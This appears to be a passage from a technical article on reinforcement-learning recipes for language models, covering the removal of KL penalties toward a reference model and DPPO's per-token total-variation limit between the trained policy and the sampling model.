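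Many recent recipes do not penalize divergence from a reference model. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use no reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set β to zero. Training logs can still show a KL curve without the penalty, as in Lambert's example of an OLMo-2-7B run with β = 0, where the curve measures drift that the objective does not penalize.

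Developers of these recipes worry more about the gap between the model being trained and the slightly different model that generates its samples. One method, DPPO, estimates the total variation between the two at each token and ignores tokens where it is too large. This limits how far the policy moves from the model that generated its recent samples, but not how far it moves from the reference model. Even a strict limit of 0.01 on the total variation of each update would allow the policy to move all its probability outside the reference model's support in 100 updates.
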